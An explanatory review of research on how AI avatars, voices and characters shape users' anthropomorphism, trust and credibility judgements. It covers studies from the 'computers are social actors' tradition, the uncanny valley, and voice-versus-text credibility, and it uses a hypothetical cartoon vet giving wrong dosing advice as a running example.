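# How characterful avatars and voices change users' trust and testing of AI systems

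## What avatars, voices and characters are, and how their effects are measured

People encounter AI systems as text, as a voice and, increasingly, as an animated figure with a name and a distinctive manner. Researchers in human-computer interaction study how this presentation affects people's willingness to believe a system, comply with its requests, forgive its mistakes and try to make it fail.

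A dog owner might ask an AI whether ibuprofen is safe for the dog and be told, wrongly, that a small dose is fine. Ibuprofen is poisonous to dogs. The answer could appear as plain text, a warm, unhurried voice could read it aloud, or a cartoon vet called Pip could speak it while looking out of the screen and nodding. The words and the danger to the dog are the same in all three cases, but the presentation may affect whether the owner believes the answer, gives the dog the pills or calls a real vet first.

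### Personality, voice, figure and body

Pip has a personality, a voice and a face, but a system can have any one of these without the others. A character is a stable, recognisable personality that a system presents, and text alone can convey one. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2023, is an example. According to Coursera's *What Is Grok*, xAI modelled it on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and gave it what the company calls a "rebellious streak". Users also create characters. Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, mention a woman who reportedly held a wedding ceremony in Okayama, Japan, with a persona she had created on ChatGPT.

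AI voices often come without an avatar. ChatGPT's voice mode offers nine voices, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), which presents the current version, does not describe a figure for any of them.

An avatar is a drawn or animated figure that represents the system on a screen. The same avatar can have different characters. Grok's app has included Rudi, a red panda in a hoodie who tells bedtime stories, but when the user switches him to "bad Rudy", he swears and hurls insults, as a reviewer found in Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature*. People can also care about a physical robot that doesn't converse. Since January 2015, Buddhist temples in Japan have held memorial services for AIBO robot dogs that nobody can repair any longer, and Hamada and Gu report that one head priest has memorialised nearly 900 of them.

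Embodiment means giving a system a perceptible form, such as an avatar, a voice or a robot body. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (Cheng, Bloch and colleagues, 2026) tested embodiment through sound alone. Each of the 24 participants had four three-minute chats with an AI about light subjects, such as a recent holiday. In some chats, the voice seemed to come from a fixed spot in the room, and cameras tracked the listener's head so that the voice stayed there when the listener turned. In some, the AI made the noises of a person doing things, such as typing on a laptop or picking up toy blocks. Both additions strengthened the feeling that someone else was there. But the noises also made the AI seem less attentive, hurt comprehension of what it said and left a worse impression of it, perhaps because people who type during a conversation do not seem to be listening. Measuring only presence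 would have missed these drawbacks.

### What is on the market in late 2026

Most people who talk aloud to an AI talk to a voice with no face. In July 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Live, the set of models behind ChatGPT's current voice mode. The models can listen and speak at the same time, so they say "mhmm" while the user talks and tolerate interruptions. OpenAI said more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, though that count includes people using dictation, who may not hear a voice in return. In September OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers, promising them more control over how their voice agents speak and act (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). Grok and Google's Gemini also hold spoken conversations.

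Faces have been a less settled feature of AI assistants. In October 2025, Microsoft introduced Mico, a small animated blob that reacts as the user speaks, for the voice mode of its assistant Copilot. *Farewell, Mico* (Bishop, 2026) groups it with Bob, Clippy and Cortana, earlier Microsoft characters that did not last. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* explains that the company is removing Mico from voice mode in waves from August 2026, while keeping the voice. Mico will remain as a tutor in a feature called Learn Live, where lessons give the character more to react to. The removal does not prove that the face put users off, since Microsoft dropped group chats and its experimental Labs in the same overhaul and gives no figures on how people responded to Mico.

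In July 2025 xAI, which now trades as SpaceXSI, added companions to Grok, each with a moving avatar and an expressive voice. The best known was Ani, an anime girl designed to flirt with the user. Euronews (2025) reported that Musk was preparing a male companion, Valentine, and that the company was hiring an engineer for "waifus", fictional characters whom fans treat as romantic partners. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated in October, still cover voice chat in Grok, and a Coursera guide that includes features from January 2026 lists companions with different personas. Hardware makers are trying the idea too. In January 2026 Razer, which makes gaming equipment, announced a companion that appears as a 5.5-inch hologram on the desk.

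### Trust, and what people do

Trust is the attitude that a system will do what one needs. Reliance is acting on a system's output, with or without trust. The dog owner may doubt Pip but give the pill anyway because no clinic is open at two in the morning. Another owner may think Pip is wonderful and still call the vet because the stakes are too high to depend on one source. Convenience, stakes and a lack of alternatives affect reliance without changing trust, so measuring only one can give a misleading picture of the other.

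The easiest way to measure trust as an attitude is a questionnaire. Participants use a system and then rate, for example from 1 to 7, how far they agree with statements such as "I can depend on this system". Credibility ratings are narrower. People judge whether a particular answer is accurate or believable, or whether its source seems competent and honest. Someone can find Pip credible on dogs but have little trust in the system as a whole. Both methods record only what people are willing to report, and a participant who has just spent ten minutes with a friendly figure may be reluctant to give it a low rating.

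Economists devised the trust game in the 1990s to measure trust by how much money a person will risk on a partner. A player receives, for instance, 10 coins and may send any number of them to the partner. The experimenter triples whatever the player sends, and the partner then decides how much to give back. A player who sends 6 coins ends with 13 if the partner returns half of the resulting 18, and with 4 if the partner returns nothing. In studies of AI, the partner is a program that the researchers have scripted, and they compare how much people send to it when it has a face or a voice and when it has neither.

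The stake gives the player something to lose, but it also reflects the player's taste for risk and ideas about what a program would want with coins. The game also concerns a particular kind of trust, whether the partner will exploit the player. The dog owner has a different problem, because Pip isn't trying to cheat anyone but is wrong.

Studies of advice often measure how far a system's suggestion moves a person's answer. Participants make an estimate, see the system's suggestion and then give a final answer. Suppose someone guesses that a city has 400,000 inhabitants, the system suggests 800,000 and the person settles on 700,000. The person has moved 300,000 of the 400,000 between the first guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it entirely.

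Relying heavily on advice helps people when the advice is good. To learn whether a face helps or harms, researchers therefore have to include wrong suggestions and count how often people follow those too. If an avatar makes people give more weight to right and wrong answers alike, it has increased their trust without improving their ability to tell when to trust the system. The goal is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is.

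Verification means checking an answer against another source. Researchers can measure it by counting how often participants open a link or run a search, or by timing how long they spend doing so. These measures are hard to compare between text and voice, because a typed answer can include a link and stays on the screen for rereading, while a spoken one is gone in a few seconds. If listeners check less than readers, the reason may be that they trust the voice more or that they had no link to open.

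Companies often measure which system people prefer. To test GPT-Live, OpenAI had people compare it with the older voice mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes, and they strongly preferred GPT-Live for its flow, turn-taking and naturalness. This is good evidence that people like talking to it, but it doesn't show whether they believe more of what it says.

### How large is a difference?

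Studies report results on different scales, so researchers often convert them into an effect size, which expresses a difference relative to how much people's scores vary. The most common is Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores spread around the average. If people who used plain text rate their trust at 4.3 out of 7 on average, people who met an avatar rate it at 4.8, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1.0, then d is (4.8 − 4.3) / 1.0, or 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the avatar group would rate their trust above the text group's average, compared with 50% if the avatar made no difference.

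By convention, a Cohen's d of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. These labels don't reflect the stakes. If an avatar raised the share of people who follow a dangerous piece of advice from 50% to 60%, d would be only about 0.2.

Small effects are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.5 at the usual significance threshold, a study comparing two separate groups needs about 64 people in each. For a d of 0.2, it needs nearly 400 in each. A study needs fewer people when every participant tries every version, as in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, because each person serves as their own comparison. But even such a study will often miss an effect much below about 0.6 if it has only 24 participants, so a modest effect may well exist when a study of that size finds no effect.

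### The face or the conversation

The dog owner example is artificial because the words stay the same, whereas in real use they would differ. People may speak differently to a cartoon vet than to a text box. They might chat, mention that the dog is a puppy or ask whether Pip is sure, and the model would then reply differently. The owner who met Pip has then both seen a face and had a different conversation, and if that owner trusts the system more, either could be the reason.

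Researchers can estimate two effects of an avatar. The total effect is the whole difference the avatar makes, including any changes in what the user says and what the model replies. A company deciding whether to ship an avatar wants this estimate, because its customers will experience both the avatar and the changes it causes. The isolated effect is the difference the face makes when the conversation is exactly the same with and without it. This is the effect a psychologist would measure to learn whether a face makes the same sentence more believable.

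Hamada and Gu built Deskmate to measure the total effect. The software adds an avatar to a commercial voice AI without altering the service. The participant opens ChatGPT's or Grok's voice mode in a browser tab and shares that tab with Deskmate, which captures the AI's voice. The software uses features such as loudness and sudden rises in volume to compute how far to open the avatar's mouth and which of five expressions to show. It does not analyse the meaning of the words, so a "concerned" look follows the rhythm of the speech and may be unrelated to the subject. It does not use the microphone or keep a transcript.

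With a new instrument from Hamada and Gu, researchers can randomly assign participants to see no avatar, a still one, or the same one with its mouth moving in time with the voice. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of adding a picture, and comparing the last two shows the effect of adding movement. The online version hides the avatar before the final questionnaire so that everyone answers on the same screen. Hamada and Gu have not yet run a user study with the instrument.

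Hamada and Gu warn against trying to recover the avatar's isolated effect afterwards by comparing only participants whose conversations went equally well. As an invented example, suppose half the participants are talkative and rate their trust at 5, half are reserved and rate it at 4, and the avatar changes neither rating. The avatar does make reserved people talk more, so everyone has a lively conversation with it, but only talkative people do without it. Across all participants, average trust is 4.5 in both groups, which correctly shows no effect. Among lively conversations only, the average is 5 without the avatar, because those participants are all talkative, and 4.5 with it, because they include everyone. The avatar therefore wrongly appears to lower trust by half a point. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but selecting participants by something the avatar had changed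 made the groups different again.

The sound way to isolate the effect of the face is to fix the conversation in advance, for example by playing everyone the same recording and changing only the picture. But participants can then only watch and listen. They can't ask the assistant follow-up questions, so the experiment leaves out much of what makes a talking assistant different from a video.

Studies that use a commercial service have a further weakness because the service changes. Hamada and Gu advise researchers to record the date and version of whatever they test. ChatGPT's previous voice mode waited for silence before answering and could mistake a short pause for the end of a turn, so it tended to interrupt. Its replacement, GPT-Live, converses more smoothly and hands difficult questions to a stronger model in the background. A 2025 experiment on ChatGPT's voice therefore measured responses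 to clumsier conversation and weaker answers than the service now offers. If trust in the voice has risen since, better answers may be the reason.

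## Perceived agency: when people treat a machine as someone

A dog owner who consults Pip may thank him, apologise for repeating a question or feel rude closing the app while he is talking. Few people treat a thermometer this way. These social responses are behaviours, and they can occur without anthropomorphism, which is attributing human traits to something that is not human. An owner may thank Pip by reflex and still think of him as a cartoon attached to a program.

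Psychologists have four main explanations for why a face or a voice leads people to treat a machine as someone. They imply different answers to practical questions, such as whether the effect wears off and whether it extends to trust.

### Automatic manners

The oldest explanation for why people treat a machine as someone is that they can't help it. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people respond to computers and television as they would to real people and places, usually without noticing. For nearly all of the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain had no need to tell a social partner from an imitation. Reeves and Nass illustrated the response with a story about the ventriloquist Shari Lewis, who took her puppet Lamb Chop to a hearing in the US Congress. After Lamb Chop made a statement about violence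 on television, a senator asked Lewis whether she agreed with the puppet, and none of the senators laughed straight away.

Reeves and Nass predicted from this that everyone, including computer experts, would respond socially to computers, and that plain text on an ordinary screen would be enough to trigger the response. Knowing that the machine isn't a person would weaken the response only a little, because holding it back takes effort that a tired or distracted person won't make.

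Experiments by Nass's group seemed to support the view that people automatically apply social rules to computers. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023), which criticizes that view, describes a 1997 experiment in which a computer taught people some facts. Half the people heard a male voice and the rest a female voice. Those who heard the male voice thought the computer knew more about technology than about romance, and those who heard the female voice thought the reverse. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed this line of work, concluded that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly, and rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation.

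The founding experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to judge someone's work more kindly when that person is the one asking. Nass and his colleagues had a desktop computer teach students 20 facts about American culture, test them and then praise its own teaching. The students then rated the session on either the same computer or an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer gave the session an average score of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who moved.

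Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original script with 132 participants in the Netherlands. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) This time both groups gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. The students of the early 1990s used computers mostly for e-mail and word processing, and a machine that commented on their answers was new to them.

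The explanation is plausible but hard to test with one replication. The 1994 study had ten people in each group, which is enough to reliably detect only a very large effect, with a Cohen's d of about 1.3. The original gap may have been partly luck, in which case the effect has not worn off. Heyselaar also sorts earlier studies loosely by how novel their technology was. A text chatbot in 2003 counts as familiar, while a voice-operated navigation system in 2005 counts as new. Some participants may also have been polite on both computers because they assumed the two shared data.

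The computer in this experiment had no face or voice and never called itself "I". The replication therefore undermines the claim that even minimal cues always trigger social behaviour, but it doesn't show how people would respond to Pip. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the theory should still hold for chatbots because they are still emerging and send richer social signals than a desktop computer did. The first reason is getting weaker now that more than a billion people use AI.

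### Why some people see more of a person than others

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory that gives three causes for why anthropomorphism varies in strength. First, people know more about humans than about anything else, so they fall back on that knowledge when something resembles a human. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* explains that eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger this. Second, people want to understand and predict the things around them, a drive the three psychologists call effectance motivation and Waytz discusses in the chapter *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*. Someone whose software keeps malfunctioning may decide that it is in a bad mood, because moods are a familiar kind of cause. Third, people want company.

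Reeves and Nass expected much the same response from everybody. Under the three-factor theory, though, Pip should seem more like a person to an owner who lives alone than to one with a full house, and more like a person when his answers are erratic than when they are predictable. The second effect could make it harder for users to recognize that a system is unreliable.

Epley points to brain scans in which people thinking about objects used the same regions they use to work out what other people are thinking. That supports the idea that people reason about gadgets with the mental processes they use for humans, but it doesn't show that they believe the gadgets have minds.

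### Thinking and feeling

A character might suggest one side of a mind without the other. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) asked people to rate the mental capacities of a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God, a robot and other entities. The ratings fell along two dimensions. Experience covers feelings such as hunger, pain and fear, and agency covers capacities such as self-control, memory and moral judgement. People rated the robot low on experience and moderate on agency.

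Suppose Pip winces when the owner says the dog is limping. The wince suggests that he feels something, so it should raise his perceived experience, and the owner might hesitate to insult him. If he offers to find a clinic and compare prices, he appears to plan and choose. That should raise his perceived agency, and the owner might then blame him for bad advice. A more expressive face could therefore make people kinder to a system without making them more likely to believe it.

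Clark and Fischer object that knowing a robot is rated low in experience and moderate in agency doesn't tell people how to behave toward it, such as how to hold a conversation with it.

### Playing along

Clark, a psychologist at Stanford, and Fischer, a linguist in Denmark, also start from puppets but reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Reeves and Nass. They think people treat social robots as depictions of characters, the way they treat puppets. In 1964 the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen had his dummy, Charlie McCarthy, ask Bergen's daughter Candice to go dancing. She said it was a great idea, though she knew her father was doing the talking. A person who kicks a ball to Honda's humanoid robot Asimo can think of it as a machine with a battery, as a prop like a puppet, or as a fellow who enjoys football, and can switch between these views from moment to moment.

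In one account, a Danish woman referred to as Beth took a glass of water from a serving robot. When the robot said "Cheers!", she raised her glass and said "Cheers" back, though the robot had no arms to raise a glass. A moment later she was talking about it to her friends in Danish, a language it had not used, which would have been rude in front of a guest. Her two companions never addressed the robot.

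Clark and Fischer argue that social responses to machines are not automatic, mainly because they are so uneven. In one laboratory study, 97% of the young participants returned a robot's greeting, but the figure was 78% in the lobby of a Danish concert hall and 40% for a talking wheelchair. About half of the people who typed messages to a robot receptionist opened with a greeting. These people were also politer and made more small talk, while the rest used the robot like an information kiosk. Clark and Fischer accept that some of the processes involved, such as understanding speech, are automatic, but they hold that people can decline to join in.

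On this account, an owner who chats with Pip need not be deceived and can stop pretending at any point. But Clark and Fischer note that a depicted character can take part in real activities, as when Asimo kicks a real ball. An owner who is only playing along with a cartoon vet may still harm the dog by giving it ibuprofen.

Stanford News' *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots* calls the depiction account controversial, and dozens of researchers replied to it in the journal that published it. Some argued that ordinary anthropomorphism explains the behaviour without any pretence, since people also talk to objects that depict nobody. Others argued that people treat a robot as an actual agent during an interaction and think of it as a depiction only when they reflect on it later. The account seems more plausible for openly fictional characters, such as AI streamers,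 than for a plain voice that answers tax questions.

### What a questionnaire adds

To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know what people really think of the system, and asking them turns out to be a poor way to find out. In the first of two studies in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people in ten countries, each of whom spent at least four minutes typing to a chatbot in their own language about everyday subjects such as food. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in the late summer of 2024. The participants knew it was an AI, and its instructions forbade it to claim human characteristics.

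Afterwards, the participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales. About 68% chose one of the two most humanlike points, and 25% chose one of the two most machinelike. Counted the same way, 90% rated it intelligent, 78% empathetic and 75% conscious.

The researchers also asked an open-ended question about what had made people feel that they were, or were not, talking to a human. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well the chatbot understood their point of view and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

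Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the rating scale gave people the idea. Someone who has just had a pleasant chat about noodles and must then answer a question about consciousness may choose a high number because the chat was good. Some people may also have taken the word to mean little more than "alert".

The two figures don't contradict each other, though, because they measure different things. A person might think a chatbot is conscious and still name its quick replies as the thing that felt human. So neither figure counts the people who believe a chatbot is conscious. The 0.5% shows that consciousness was not what people had noticed.

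Children had similar trouble with a robot called Robovie. Clark and Fischer discuss a 2012 study in which 90 participants aged 9 to 15 spent a quarter of an hour with it and then answered questions. About 60% said that Robovie had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell him. These answers are compatible if the feelings belong to the character and the sale is of the machine. Another question was whether Robovie was alive, and 38% would not say yes or no.

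Reeves and Nass distrusted surveys for the opposite reason. They thought people respond socially without knowing it, so a survey would miss the effect. Questionnaires can therefore fail to capture responses that people have not noticed and create beliefs that they did not hold until asked. They are more useful for comparing groups. If one group meets Pip with a face and another meets Pip without one, and both answer the same loaded question, the wording inflates both scores, but the difference between them can still be informative.

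The levels are also hard to compare across countries. Participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot's human-likeness at 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Part of that gap may come from differences in how people use rating scales. The researchers found no significant difference between heavy and light users of AI, which is weak evidence against Heyselaar's suggestion that social treatment fades with familiarity. All of these findings concern text. In a second study, a more humanlike version of the chatbot did not increase trust on average.

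### Human and machine partners compared

Another approach is to compare how people behave with a human partner and with a machine in the same situation. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) covers 162 such studies and pools the results of 146. It includes only studies in which the machine performed as well as the human. The machines were chatbots, virtual humans and robots, among others, and some were secretly controlled by a person.

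The table gives differences as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. A negative number means people showed less of the response toward the machine.

| Response to the partner | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing agency | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Attributing responsibility | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
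| Seeing the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Liking | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Feeling that someone is there | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
| Trust, by people's own account | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Trust, in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

People shared less with machines than with humans, felt less guilt toward them, and gave them less credit and blame, but trusted them about as much. The evidence for equal trust is strong for behaviour, which here includes both taking risks on a partner and relying on one. People may still report trusting machines somewhat less than humans.

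Mind perception may explain this split. Players in a trust game send money to a partner hoping to get more back, and a machine can return money as well as a person can. But a player who simply gives money away does it for the partner's sake, and a machine that feels nothing can't benefit from the gift. Zhou and colleagues similarly conclude that people grant machines the same practical value as humans but not the same value in themselves. *One size fits all* (2026) is consistent with this, since people did not show robots the small considerations they show other humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots.

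These numbers contradict the strict version of the automatic view, in which people treat a machine the same as a person. The view fits the trust results best, but every machine in those studies performed as well as its human counterpart, so equal trust may mean only that people trust partners who do well. The result doesn't show whether adding a face to a mediocre system raises trust in it.

The gaps also depended on the setting. People rated machines clearly less competent than human partners when the two looked different (g = −0.61), but when they looked alike the gap shrank to −0.17 and was no longer significant. People attributed far less agency to machines than to humans in face-to-face meetings (−1.25, from only four studies), and the gap was much smaller through a screen (−0.37). People who imagined an interaction held the machine much less responsible than a human, while the few studies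 with a live interaction found little difference. Clark and Fischer's account suggests that people generally rate machines lower partly because they look past the character to the company that built it. The studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, so most of the machines conversed far less well than current ones.

Machines and humans usually differ in what they say and how they look. To isolate the effect of belief, some researchers show everyone a virtual human and vary only whether people think a person or a computer is controlling it. Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and colleagues (2023) combined 20 such virtual-reality studies, with 911 participants in total. People who thought a person was in control had a stronger sense that somebody was with them (g = 0.65) and judged the figure more favourably (g = 0.30). Their behaviour toward it did not differ detectably.

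Felnhofer and colleagues infer that people's beliefs affect their deliberate judgements but not their automatic behaviour. This keeps part of Reeves and Nass's proposal and narrows its scope. It fits the behavioural trust result from Zhou and colleagues, though not their result on sharing money, in which people gave a machine less. Sharing is also behaviour, but people have time to think about it. The virtual-reality studies had only about 46 people each, so they may have missed modest differences in behaviour.

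### The uncanny valley and cartoon faces

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that making a figure more humanlike increases its appeal only up to a point. In his account, a toy robot is more appealing than an industrial arm because it is a little like a person. Appeal keeps growing with likeness until the figure is almost human, when it suddenly seems cold and eerie. Its appeal recovers only when nobody could tell it from a real person. Mori drew this as a curve with a dip near the end, known as the uncanny valley, and thought that movement would make the dip deeper. He based the curve on personal experience and conjecture.

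Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables*, pooled 72 studies and found a large uncanny valley effect (g = 1.01). Its size depended on how researchers made the figures. Distorting a face's features until it no longer looked real produced the largest effect (1.46). That is a fair test of the psychology, but no company would choose such a face for a product. Comparing existing robots, animated characters and people produced an effect of 1.20.

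*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) covered only real robots, seen in person or in photographs and videos. Across 49 studies and 3,556 people, robots that seemed more human were more likable, at least at low to medium levels of human-likeness. The researchers could not test for the expected drop in liking for almost-human robots because hardly any of the robots were humanlike enough. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating for human-likeness was 2.61 and the highest was 4.14. The two meta-analyses are therefore compatible. Almost-human figures put people off, but most of the robots that researchers have shown to people are much less humanlike.

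By the same reasoning, cartoon characters should not fall into the uncanny valley, because they don't look human enough. Mico the blob, Rudi the red panda and Ani the anime girl would all be hard to mistake for a person. The evidence that such characters avoid the valley is indirect. NAO, a small, toy-like robot that accounts for a third of the ratings collected by Mara and colleagues, was more likable than the average robot. Diel and colleagues found a large effect (0.99) in studies that varied how real a figure looked, for instance by drawing it as a cartoon or simplifying the computer model. Drawing style evidently matters a great deal, but this average doesn't show whether people liked the cartoons best. Mara and colleagues left out drawings and virtual figures. The idea that stylised characters avoid the valley is therefore reasonable, but it is largely inferred from studies in which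 people mostly looked at the figures and had little or no conversation with them.

A talking cartoon might still unsettle people in other ways. Some of the experiments Diel and colleagues collected made figures uncanny by giving an animated human a synthetic voice, or the reverse. A drawn vet with a lifelike voice is a similar mismatch, although film audiences have accepted human voices from cartoon animals for generations. Gray and Wegner proposed in 2012 that a machine seems uncanny when people think it can feel, and one of their tests used only a written description of a supercomputer. If they are right, saying that he gets lonely at night could make Pip eerie, however he is drawn.

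A character designed to avoid eeriness may also lose some authority. Zhou and colleagues found the gap in perceived competence when the machine looked unlike its human counterpart, and a cartoon looks little like a human vet.

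## Belief: whether a voice or a face makes answers more credible

A cartoon vet may carry less authority than a human one, but critics of humanlike AI mostly worry that a character will carry too much. In LSE's *Should we trust the voice of AI*, Dr Schmitt, a researcher who studies how such systems talk, says that people tend to believe anything that sounds polished, human and intelligent, even when they know it is a machine. Spelled out, the worry is an argument in four steps:

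1. Humanlike cues, such as a voice, a face or the word "I", lead people to attribute more human traits to a system.
2. Attributing more human traits to a system leads people to trust it more.
3. Trusting a system more leads people to check its answers less.
4. Humanlike cues therefore lead people to rely on systems more than they should.

The conclusion follows only if each claim describes a cause. If people who see Pip as a person also trust him, a generous temperament could be producing both attitudes. Effects also shrink along a causal chain. Suppose a voice raises anthropomorphism by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of anthropomorphism raises trust by 0.3. The voice then raises trust by 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 4,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. The argument could therefore be sound even though most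 experiments found no effect on trust, but an effect this small would also be less worrying.

Humanlike cues could also change what people believe without anthropomorphism. For example, a listener may miss a mistake that a reader would catch, even if the voice sounds mechanical. Researchers have used voices, chatbots and robots to test the links from cue to anthropomorphism to trust. These links concern what people think and don't cover whether trusting people check less, which is a question about behaviour.

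### Adding a voice to the text

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a voice on 2,165 US adults aged 18 to 90. Participants clicked a button to ask a scripted chatbot 20 prepared questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone received the same answers, but some participants only read them, while others also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The researchers separately varied whether each answer began "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

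After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was and how risky an error would be, and said whether they would check it against other sources. At the end they rated how trustworthy and how humanlike the system was.

The voice made the system seem slightly more human, with an effect equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.17. People who heard the voice also rated the answers as more accurate. This gain was larger than average for health questions and smaller for medications and careers. But the voice did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought a mistake would be, or how likely they were to say they would check.

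The risk question was probably a poor measure of trust, since a wrong answer about medication is dangerous whoever gives it. The difference between the accuracy and trustworthiness results may be partly statistical. Participants rated accuracy 20 times each and trustworthiness only once, so the experiment could detect smaller effects on accuracy than on trustworthiness. That doesn't explain the result for the checking question, which participants also answered 20 times.

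The system's use of "I" had less effect than its voice. It did not make the system seem more human, but it made answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky, and answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert when the topic was medications and like someone giving an opinion when it was careers. They also suggest that people stopped noticing an opening phrase they saw 20 times.

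There was a very clear link between rating the system as more humanlike and rating it as more trustworthy, but the voice raised human-likeness ratings without raising trustworthiness ratings. One explanation is that human-likeness does not cause trust, and that people who are enthusiastic about technology give high ratings on both. Another is that it does cause trust, but the voice increased human-likeness too little to have a noticeable effect. Even if the link were entirely causal, the small rise in human-likeness would have raised trustworthiness by a d of roughly 0.1 at most, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

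Two years later, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, compared generations using the same kind of scripted chatbot. Among 1,530 US adults, Gen Z (aged 18 to 26) saw the chatbot as less human than older people did, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate. But the voice raised human-likeness and perceived accuracy in every generation, and the researchers found no sign that its effects differed between generations. This is slight evidence against the idea that only people unused to talking machines respond to a voice, although experiments need many more people to detect a difference between effects than to detect the effects themselves.

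A voice's accent can matter too. *Believing Anthropomorphism* describes a 2018 experiment by Torre and colleagues in which people invested money in a system that spoke with different British accents. They invested more when it had a standard southern English accent than when it had a Liverpool or Birmingham one, but only if it paid them well.

### Hearing instead of reading

In the experiments by Cohn and her colleagues, the words stayed on the screen while the voice read them, but on a smart speaker with no screen, the voice replaces the text. Gaiser and Utz (2024) tested this in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, with two experiments on 399 and 398 people living in Germany. Some participants read answers from an invented service called Yoursearch as search-engine snippets, while others heard a smart speaker read the same words. Each participant received six answers, on subjects such as the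 dangers of e-cigarettes, the number of bones in the body and what to do if you meet a wolf. Half the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed the wolf.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described each answer. Listeners gave higher ratings than readers in both experiments (d ≈ 0.25). The averages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, shown separately for true and false answers.

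| | Accurate answers | Answers with errors | Penalty for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, reading | 5.73 | 5.16 | 0.57 |
| First experiment, listening | 5.85 | 5.49 | 0.36 |
| Second experiment, reading | 5.75 | 5.25 | 0.50 |
| Second experiment, listening | 5.86 | 5.55 | 0.31 |

Hearing a correct answer rather than reading it added only about 0.1 to its credibility, which could easily be chance, while hearing a wrong answer added about 0.3. Most of the voice's advantage therefore came from listeners penalising mistakes less than readers did. By this measure, a voice would add little to Pip's credibility when he is right about ibuprofen and more when he is wrong.

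Listeners also seemed to care less about sources than readers did. In the first experiment, readers gave answers with no named source a lower average rating than answers from a reputable one (5.37 against 5.65), but listeners rated the two about the same (5.79 against 5.80). In the second experiment, neither group penalised unsourced answers, so the evidence for a difference between readers and listeners is weak. The listeners' results still matter because smart speakers often don't say where an answer comes from.

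In two experiments reported in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein, Utz and colleagues, 2024), 1,222 people received the same general-knowledge passages as a static encyclopedia page, a video of a chatbot typing out its reply, or speech from a voice assistant. Half the passages contained factual errors or contradicted themselves. People found the spoken passages more credible than the encyclopedia page in both experiments, and they were worse at telling sound passages from faulty ones. Removing the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia for some participants in the second experiment made no difference, so the effect was not due to the reputation of those products.

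Results for the typed reply were less consistent. In the first experiment, people's judgement was about as good with it as with the encyclopedia page, and better than with the voice. In the second, their judgement was worse than with the page and about as bad as with the voice, even though they could reread the typed words. If watching a reply type itself out can weaken people's judgement, part of the effect comes from conversation itself. Adding a voice to a chatbot would then change less than replacing an encyclopedia with a voice assistant.

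Utz offers two explanations for why spoken answers seem more credible. In conversation, people normally assume that the other party is telling the truth and don't ask for sources. Speech is also harder to process, because a listener can't go back and compare sentences. The results fit both explanations. People found the spoken passages harder to follow than the written ones. They also felt more strongly that they were dealing with an intelligent being when they heard the voice (3.41 out of 7 in the first experiment) or watched the chatbot type (3.72) than when they read the page (2.49), and those who felt this more found the information more credible. But this feeling wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the belief. Enjoyment is an unlikely cause, because people enjoyed the voice no more than the other forms.

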